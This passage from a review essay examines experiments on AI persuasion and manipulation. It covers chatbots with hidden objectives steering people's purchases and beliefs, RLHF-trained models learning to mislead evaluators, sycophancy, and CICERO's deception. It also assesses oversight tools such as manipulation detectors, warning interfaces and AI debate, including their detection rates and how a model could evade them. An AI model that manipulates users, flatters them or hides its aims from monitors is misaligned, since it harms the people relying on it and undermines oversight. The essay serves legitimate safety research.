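People who are inclined to think hard seem slightly harder to persuade. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about traits that might make them easy to persuade. Need for cognition, the inclination to engage in effortful thinking, stood out. For each standard deviation higher that students scored on it, the AI persuaded them about four percentage points less often. This effect is small next to the 46-point difference between helpful and unhelpful advisers that accompanied feedback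 in the third experiment. The link with need for cognition is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that encouraging people to think harder would protect them.

Danry and colleagues found no such benefit from cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an intuitive but wrong answer. People who did well on the three short puzzles used to measure it were no less affected by deceptive feedback. The two findings are compatible, since being able to reason carefully is different from being inclined to do so. Three puzzles also measure a person's ability only roughly.

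People who said they knew the subject were not reliably better at resisting false answers. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave better first answers, but the AI persuaded them just as easily as other students. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Both studies used self-ratings, which may reflect overconfidence as well as knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, however, participants who said they had relied on what they knew trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

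Low trust in AI gave only partial protection. Danry and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels without explanations, but adding explanations had no smaller an effect on people who trusted it less. Fan and colleagues describe people with high initial trust as especially vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers higher than other participants did. These people were less suspicious overall, but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the largest gap between their ratings of the two (5.78 and 4.61).

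### From the laboratory to everyday use

Several features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade than they would be in daily life. Jones and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong when they rely on intuition, and their adviser always disagreed with participants in the last conversation. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and could not search the web. People might also defend their views on politics or their own health more firmly than their beliefs about the water level in a swimming pool. Jones and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so some participants may have changed their minds again by the next day.

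Other features could have had the opposite effect. Participants in the first experiment had only five conversations, lasting little more than a minute on average, whereas someone who has used the same chatbot for months may have come to depend on it. The adviser also had no choice about which answers to defend. A system with a hidden incentive could choose to lie only when it expected to succeed, and not about questions like the sourdough puzzle.

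The samples were narrow. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. All the evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback comes from these three experiments. The fourth used older adults recruited online, but everyone who received advice also got feedback. Danry and colleagues recruited online in the United States, and Fan and colleagues recruited both people from a university and online workers. None of these studies tested professionals working in their own field, who would have more relevant knowledge and more to lose.

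Participants may also have been more suspicious than ordinary users. Jones and colleagues' consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception, and their instructions warned that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. Users of commercial chatbots often see a similar warning about mistakes, but nobody asks them to consent to deception. If the notice made participants more suspicious, the results understate the danger, but it could also have reassured them that nothing serious was at stake. Danry and colleagues told participants about the deceptive feedback only at the end, and the feedback still changed their beliefs, so the effect does not depend on such a notice. None of these studies compared people who had read a notice about deception with people who had not.

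## Experiments in which the AI hides its aim or flatters the user

A language model that argues for a wrong answer to a factual question usually has to say something false, which a person can catch by looking it up. Advice about which product to buy or how to handle a quarrel is harder to check. A model can steer someone without lying, and the person may never find out that another choice would have been better for them. Researchers study this by giving a model a hidden objective and comparing what people want or believe before and after they talk to it.

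### Choices steered by a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions with help from GPT-4o. Each person faced either three purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or three emotional difficulties (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The bad purchases were a product that resembled an online scam, one that exceeded the stated budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The bad ways of coping were withdrawing from the problem, venting and self-blame.

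Participants rated the four options on a 10-point scale, talked to an assistant for at least 10 turns, and rated the options again. Some talked to a neutral assistant instructed to serve the user's interests. Others talked to an assistant whose instructions gave it a hidden objective, to earn points by steering the user's choice. It earned 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

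| | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: shifted towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
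| Emotional: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for harmful shifts in purchases with the hidden objective and the neutral assistant. The effect size in the results section fits the figures in the table.)

Harmful shifts include moves from one bad option to another, so not everyone counted in those rows gave up the best option. Some people moved to a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant. Compared with that baseline, the hidden objective raised the share making harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation, and the list of tactics added nothing.

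Sabour and colleagues counted only the participants who said, without being asked, that they suspected the assistant, so the share who noticed something was probably higher. In the purchase scenarios, about 11 of roughly 38 participants mentioned an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list of tactics, compared with about five when it had only the objective. These numbers are too small to establish that the tactics made the assistant's motive easier to notice. Harmful shifts were about equally common in the two groups, so any extra suspicion did not visibly reduce them. Group averages can't show whether the people who noticed were the ones who resisted.

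Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% found the assistant with a hidden objective helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. An assistant that listens and offers ideas may well help a person in some ways while steering them badly in another, so users who judge it by its general helpfulness have little reason to examine its advice more closely.

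Checking facts would have exposed only some of the manipulation. Fabrication was the recorded tactic in 3.9% of the third assistant's replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional difficulties. If a conversation had about 11 replies, at most four in ten conversations about purchases could have included a fabrication. Jones and colleagues' advisers, by contrast, nearly always made a false statement when they defended a false answer. Sabour and colleagues' assistant most often tried to make people feel good, a tactic called "pleasure induction" that accounted for 30% of replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional difficulties.

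Participants could have resisted some of the bad purchases without looking anything up, because they had read the budget and the descriptions of all four options before the conversation. They may have had little motive to, since the money was imaginary and the needs belonged to an invented user. People spending their own money might compare the options more carefully, but a real shop would not give them a list of four options that includes the best one.

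### Belief shift in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let people pick the question they wanted to ask, which came closer to ordinary use. They recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom for a dataset called PUPPET. The questions covered careers, money, privacy, health and relationships.

The researchers paired each question with a statement related to the adviser's possible incentive. For example, they paired the question of whether to start investing with the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are risky. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o. The belief shift is the difference between the two ratings.

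The researchers tested six versions of the adviser. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot. Two had a hidden incentive to promote the user's wellbeing, and two had no hidden incentive and presented both sides. One version in each pair also used the participant's personal profile. At every turn, the researchers offered each adviser with a hidden incentive three randomly chosen manipulation tactics, and it could use one or none.

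The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the adviser had a harmful incentive. Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, and by 15.8 in a smaller repeat with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages don't measure the effect of manipulation, because they count moves in either direction and include the conversations with neutral advisers.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. They had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations with prompts from earlier research on manipulation, dishonesty and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations with the size of the belief shift between −0.05 and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the adviser was, had a correlation of 0.14,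 which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

Using the size of the shift as the measure partly explains these results. Honest advice also changes minds, and an emotional appeal that repels someone counts the same as one that persuades them. The tactics are also hard to identify. Two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the turns they rated. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest another reason, since their assistant steered people just as well without a list of tactics. If most of the influence comes from which options an adviser recommends and how persistently, a tool that looks for guilt trips and flattery will miss it.

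Shen and colleagues stress that these tools may still recognise manipulative language. The tools don't show which users have been affected. A company that used them to choose conversations to review would not find the ones in which people changed their minds most.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the four models tested. But GPT-4o's predictions were still off by 14.3 points on average, and the other three models' by 15.6 to 16.6. Assuming that nobody changed their mind would have given an average error of 15.7, so two of the four models had slightly larger errors than that. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently help.

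Participants also rated how manipulative the adviser had seemed, but the paper does not report those ratings. A check on 17 of the conversations gives some idea of what was visible. Two annotators rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the adviser pursued a hidden incentive, and they agreed closely. Their ratings averaged 4.5 for advisers with an incentive and 1.4 for those without. The averages from an AI judge with the same instructions were much closer together, at 2.2 and 1.2. Unlike users, the annotators presumably knew which incentive to look for.

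### Automated judges of hidden intentions

Knowing what to look for also helps automated judges. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including undisclosed advertising, political slant, emotional manipulation, false claims of authority and deliberate vagueness. They set up two small language models to show one of these behaviours whenever a certain topic came up and to answer normally otherwise. The resulting test set was based on 4,000 prompts, and half the responses contained a hidden intention.

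They then asked larger models to find those responses. Depending on the version of the test, the judge received either a description of the specific behaviour or only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The table adds each judge's sensitivity, d′, which is approximate because the rates are averages over the ten kinds of behaviour.

| Judge | Told what to look for: hits / false alarms | d′ | Not told: hits / false alarms | d′ | Share of alarms correct if 1% of responses manipulate (not told) |
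|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% / 10% | 2.5 | 80% / 19% | 1.7 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% / 11% | 2.1 | 73% / 10% | 1.9 | 7% |
| o3 | 78% / 10% | 2.1 | 48% / 3% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% / 15% | 2.5 | 98% / 66% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

Without a description, OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative responses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones. The two judges have similar d′ and differ mainly in their threshold for flagging a response, though Srivastav and colleagues describe their errors as opposite weaknesses. Much the same is true of GPT-4.1 and its successor, GPT-5.4. The newer model raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulation.

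Srivastav and colleagues gave three of the judges a list of all ten behaviours, as an auditor could, without saying which one might be present. They report an improvement because hit rates rose, but false alarms rose too. By my calculation from their figures, d′ went up from 1.7 to 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but down from 1.9 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.8 to 1.6 for o3. The list seems mainly to have made the judges more likely to flag a behaviour, whether or not it was present.

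All these judges far outperformed the average person trying to detect human lies, whose d′ is about 0.24, but their task was much easier because the small models expressed their intentions openly in a single response. A capable adviser could spread its influence over a long conversation. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, since a response labelled clean for one behaviour could contain another. Even so, at the rates in the table, someone auditing a system that rarely manipulates would spend most of their time on false alarms.

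Srivastav and colleagues also looked for the ten behaviours in publicly available models, using prompts likely to bring them out, and found examples of each. Grok 3 mocked a user who felt fat and had ordered a family-size pizza. These examples show that the behaviours occur, but not that they serve an aim. A model may give a vague answer because it has an agenda or only because it is cautious, and a single response rarely shows which.

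### Misleading answers that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone instructed a model to mislead. Training could produce a similar result by accident. Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This process could reward mistakes that people fail to notice.

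Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens by training small models on two tasks and having people evaluate answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

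| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. People had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting. In the reading task, approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points while overall approval rose by less than 10, so people probably approved no more of the right answers than before.

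The evaluators did not make less effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but often passed the three to five tests that a student tried. In one case, its program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. Yet the trained model's program got past the evaluator, while the earlier one failed the first test.

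In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. They agree that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions had no answer in the text that the model saw during training. The model that awarded the scores never saw the passage. Under those conditions, a model can only learn to make its answers sound right, because it has no way to learn which answers are correct.

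Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general chatbot ratings, but with full passages instead of cut ones, a newer model and some reasoning before each answer. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but the original problem didn't return. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result. Wen's team considers the limited information a realistic part of the design, since human raters often lack time to check a long source.

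The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. Their objections give strong reason to doubt that standard training makes models this misleading, but they matter less for what the experiment found about people. The evaluators could read the whole passage and earned more for correct judgements, yet they still approved many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing.

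The experiment also casts doubt on detectors tested only on deliberate deception. One such detector, which reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programming model.

### Flattery that users welcome

Training on approval is also likely to produce sycophancy. Srivastav and colleagues mention a version of GPT-4o that its developer withdrew after it endorsed clearly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. Most users would recognise this as flattery. Flattery is harder to recognise when a user asks whether they were right to be angry with a friend, because agreement is sometimes the honest answer. To check, the user would have to ask again from the friend's side and see whether the model agrees with that too.

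*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,604 people received AI advice about conflicts with other people. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

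People who recognised flattery and objected to it would have given lower ratings, so most participants either did not notice it or did not mind. Experience would not necessarily correct them. Jones and colleagues' students learned the right answer within minutes, but someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may lose a friend and conclude that the friend was unreasonable. If developers then train the model on users' ratings, they will reward it for the answers that harmed them.

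Testers may also see less of the problem than users do. Srivastav and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues (2025) in which a model usually responded appropriately but subtly steered people who seemed vulnerable. An evaluator who asks sensible questions in a neutral tone could test such a model many times without seeing anything wrong.

### An AI that people could identify

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen *Diplomacy* board games between people and CICERO, the Meta system that Park and colleagues describe betraying England. CICERO usually outplayed the people, mainly through good strategy. The people could reliably identify it as the AI, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than human players.

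*Diplomacy* players have advantages that someone asking a chatbot for advice lacks. They expect the other players to lie, know what each one stands to gain, and see at the end of every turn whether a promised move took place. CICERO also dates from 2022, and newer language models are more fluent. Jones and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 also showed that identifying the AI is a different task from catching its lies.

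## Experiments with warnings and with opposing AI arguments

People advised by a misleading AI usually have only their own judgement to check its advice. A second AI could warn them that the adviser is manipulating them, or argue against the adviser and let them decide which is right. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly with a reliable second AI.

### Warnings during a conversation

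In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested an interface that warns people while a chatbot is manipulating them. They adapted the chatbot from the PUPPET experiment by Shen and colleagues and ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It gave advice while pursuing a harmful hidden incentive. For example, when someone asked how to manage their money, it steered them towards risky choices.

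After the adviser's third reply, the first warning appears in the middle of the screen. It says that the chatbot could be manipulative and gives the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags mark the earlier replies that used a manipulation tactic, and a short tutorial explains the other features. The interface doesn't interrupt again, but it adds a small tag to each new reply that uses a tactic. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may affect the reader and the hidden incentive it may serve. Users can also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, with the share of replies that used a tactic and a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

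Smith and colleagues settled on this design after 12 people tried a prototype. The testers rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because they found it overwhelming. They also often recognised the manipulation without help, so the researchers made the adviser subtler for the main experiment.

In that experiment, 488 adults in the United States each picked a topic from a short list and exchanged seven to ten messages with the adviser. Of the participants, 238 used DISARM and 250 used an ordinary chat window. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated the truth of a statement that fitted the adviser's aim, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 7.

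| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the adviser's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| The adviser had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The adviser was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The adviser was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The warnings reduced the average belief shift by 12 points (78%), or 0.50 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis found slightly smaller effects, of 0.35 to 0.43, for preparing people to resist persuasion. But individuals varied widely. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about three in ten of the warned people still shifted more than the average person without warnings.

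The warnings lowered people's opinion of the adviser more than their willingness to follow it. Warned participants rated it 1.8 points less ethical than unwarned participants did, but their intention to act on its advice was only 1 point lower. Both warned and unwarned participants became about 11 points more confident in their own ratings of the statement.

Telling people afterwards worked less well than warning them. At the end, the researchers revealed the hidden incentive to everyone and repeated some of the questions. Among people who had received no warnings, intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, which was still higher than the warned group's 3.23 before the disclosure.

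### How warned users replied

Smith and colleagues sorted the warned group's 1,927 messages into 16 kinds of response, grouped into five categories. A positive correlation in the table means that people who gave that kind of response more often moved further towards the adviser's aim.

| Category | Kinds of response | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | Carrying on normally; short, passive replies | 40.5% | 0.28 |
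| Disputing the content | Questioning the logic; citing one's own situation or values; giving a counterexample; asking for proof | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the adviser | Asking for specifics; refusing a suggestion; asking for the other side; rejecting a style of argument | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Reacting emotionally | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Confronting its motives | Pointing out a pattern of bias; asking whether it is manipulating; ordering it to stop | 4.6% | −0.08 |

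Even with warnings on the screen, people disputed what the adviser said roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives. One person rejected the sales pitch without asking who benefits from it, writing "could you stop pushing the paid apps".

The correlations don't show which responses protect people. Someone who finds the advice convincing will argue less, and the link with redirecting the adviser disappeared in a second analysis. The figures also can't show whether the warnings changed how people replied, because the researchers coded only the warned group's messages, and each person had sent up to three of their about eight messages before the first warning appeared.

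### Perfect warnings and no honest adviser

Before each reply in DISARM, the adviser wrote a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one incentive, and the interface took its warning labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector. The experiment therefore shows what warnings could do if a detector nearly always identified the tactic correctly.

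No such detector exists yet. The researchers had a language model label 100 replies from the text alone and compared its labels with those of two human annotators. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa with the annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, and the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. Reading the adviser's plan is not a general solution either, because a model could hide a tactic by leaving it out.

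If trained annotators often disagreed about the tactics, ordinary users probably couldn't check whether a tag was right. None of the 12 people who tried the prototype rejected a tag outright, and several felt the tags matched what they had already sensed. This may mean that the tags were good, or that people accept any plausible tag.

Warned people may have learned to recognise manipulation, or they may have discounted everything from a chatbot that the interface had called manipulative. Either would produce a smaller belief shift and lower trust. Both groups talked to the same manipulative adviser, so it would have helped to add a condition with some false tags and an adviser with no hidden incentive, like some of PUPPET's. That would have shown whether warned people still accept good advice. If they don't, a warning system could do more harm than good where manipulation is rare, because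 most of its warnings there may be false alarms about honest advice.

General trust in AI fell in both groups. On the seven-point scale, agreement that AI assistants are honest about their intentions fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without warnings and from 4.83 to 4.26 with them. Smith and colleagues attribute this to meeting a manipulative adviser, but they repeated these questions only after revealing the hidden incentive, so the revelation may have caused much of the fall. The warnings did make a difference on one question, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the warned group but hardly changed in the other.

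A simpler kind of warning doesn't need a detector. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. In one experiment, a third group also read about that model's particular motives. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. But here too, everyone who received a warning then talked to a model that was trying to persuade them.

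Warnings can also backfire. Smith and colleagues review research in which people who learned that an adviser was biased gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Frequent warnings may lose their effect as people get used to them.

### Software that flags human lies

Studies of how people judge whether someone else is lying can include honest messages, so that researchers can count false accusations. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Writers could earn £2 if a reader believed their false statement. The researchers then trained a language model on the statements to tell the true ones from the false.

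Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies, and that an accusation could cost the writer money. One group had no software, one always saw the software's verdict, one could buy the verdict for £0.05, and one could ask for it but never received it. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the accusation rates and accuracy that von Schenk and colleagues report.

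| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without software | 16% | 23% | 46% | −0.3 |
| People who always saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56% | 0.4 |
| People who could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 51% | 0.0 |
| Software alone | 81% | 47% | 67% | 0.9 |

Compared with the group that had no access to the software, people who were all shown its verdict caught more than twice as many lies and made hardly any more false accusations, so they were more discerning as well as more suspicious. People who had to pay to see the verdict also accused more honest writers, and their overall accuracy was no better than guessing. The difference in accuracy between the two groups with access could be due to chance, but both clearly accused more people than the group without it.

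Only 31% of people who could buy the verdict did, and they followed it 88% of the time. When the verdict was "lie", buyers accused the writer in 85% of cases, compared with only 40% for people who saw it without asking. In the fourth group, people who asked for the verdict and didn't get it accused writers only slightly more often than people who never asked, and the difference was not statistically significant. A greater inclination to accuse people therefore does not fully explain the buyers' behavior.

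The software was a poor basis for accusing anyone, because it labeled 47% of true statements as lies. If only 1% of statements were lies, fewer than 2% of those it flagged would be lies, so someone who acted on 85% of the flags would almost always be accusing an honest person.

People can also resist much better software than this. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an AI's verdicts on short written statements and its confidence in each verdict. The more confident the AI was, the further people's own verdicts were from the AI's, particularly when it judged a statement to be a lie. Setionago (2026) reports in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that people with the more accurate AI were right 76% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time.

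Part of this resistance may come from how the experiment measured it. People answered on the same sliding scale as the AI, so anyone with a moderate view would be further from an extreme verdict than from a cautious one. The scale does not explain why they resisted accusations most. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. That reluctance may not apply to AI, since a chatbot loses no money or reputation when a user doubts it. If so, people might follow warnings about a chatbot more readily than accusations against a person, whether or not the warnings were correct.

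### Debate and consultancy

Debate lets people compare opposing arguments instead of having to trust a machine's warning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

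Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI defends an answer it has been assigned. That answer is wrong about half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy therefore resembles a conversation with Jones and colleagues' adviser, which defended whichever answer it was given.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of debate. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after debate than after consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. In the same setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped both human and weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more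 persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But these debaters could quote the hidden text, and the judge could know that the quotations were real. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, AI judges given a debate did not consistently do better than those that answered directly.

Because people often have opinions before they hear any arguments, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions had three rounds, and judges could question the AI in both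 formats.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and black holes. In one debate, the true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false answer was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One AI pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each participant read one debate or questioned one consultant.

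The table shows the judges' answers before and after each format. Some of the figures on changed answers follow from the others by subtraction.

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
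| COVID-19, sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| COVID-19, sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Debate's advantage came almost entirely from more people keeping an answer that was right from the start, presumably because a second AI was defending it. This difference was clear for mainstream judges and in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but not statistically reliable for sceptics. In all three comparisons, the shares of people who changed from a wrong answer to a right one were similar in both formats.

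When a single AI consultant argued against a mainstream judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics in the same position kept theirs 60.9% of the time. People who already distrust official claims may also be less inclined to defer to an AI, but this difference isn't evidence that sceptics are better at detecting falsehoods in general.

Debate and consultancy also affected judges' confidence differently. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence that a claim is true and the correct answer (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's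 average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, although their accuracy did not improve.

### How far debate helps

The gains in Carro and colleagues' experiment deserve some caution. People who read a debate started below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers had balanced the sample between people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. They could have reached 50% just by abandoning their first impressions and guessing. Their final score of 57.6% is not reliably above 50%, and their nine-point lead over consultancy is not reliably above zero. The evidence that debate kept people from abandoning right answers is stronger, since only four of the 92 people who read a debate did so, compared with 18 of the 80 who questioned a consultant.

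Combining judgements helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had seen the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. After a debate, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so an organisation could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert.

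The design of both studies gave debate an advantage over consultancy, because about half the consultants were defending a falsehood. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. If people responded the same way to a more honest adviser, they would be at least as accurate as they were after debate, provided the adviser told the truth more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was honest 99% of the time, they would be right on 83% of questions, compared with 70% after debate. A debate always includes an AI that argues for a false answer, even when a single adviser would have been honest.

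However, on the rare questions where that adviser misled people, debate would raise accuracy from 37% to about 70%. As with human checking, whether to use debate depends on how much more harm a deceptive answer does than an ordinary mistake. Holding a debate about every question someone asks a chatbot would make little sense, but it might be worthwhile before a decision about surgery or a large investment.

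Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models that they considered weaker than the debater. Debate had mixed effects on these models' accuracy. When they gave the models no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models changed little.

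The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker models, which don't. But even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were. Its training data probably included many of the facts, so a debate had less room to improve its accuracy and more room to reduce it. The title compares improvement rather than accuracy, so it gives no reason to prefer a human judge on these questions. A person might still be the better choice if the AI judge could share a hidden objective with the debaters.

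### When the helper is wrong or has the same faults

Every reply in which DISARM's adviser planned a tactic received a tag. A real detector would miss some tactics, and users might then assume that untagged replies were safe. Smith and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call a "protective honeypot". An interface that helps people resist a manipulative chatbot may also reassure them that they can safely keep talking to it. Leaving would often be better, but the experiment couldn't measure how many participants would have left because they had to send at least seven messages.

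Debate has a similar weakness. In both experiments, one of the two answers was always right, and the researchers instructed one AI to defend it. Outside the laboratory, both answers might be wrong, or both AIs might leave out the same important fact. Suppose an adviser misleads people on 100 questions, and an opponent with different faults would expose 80 of the false answers. If the opponent instead shares the adviser's blind spots on half of the questions, it will miss those 50 and, at the same 80% rate, expose only 40 of the others.

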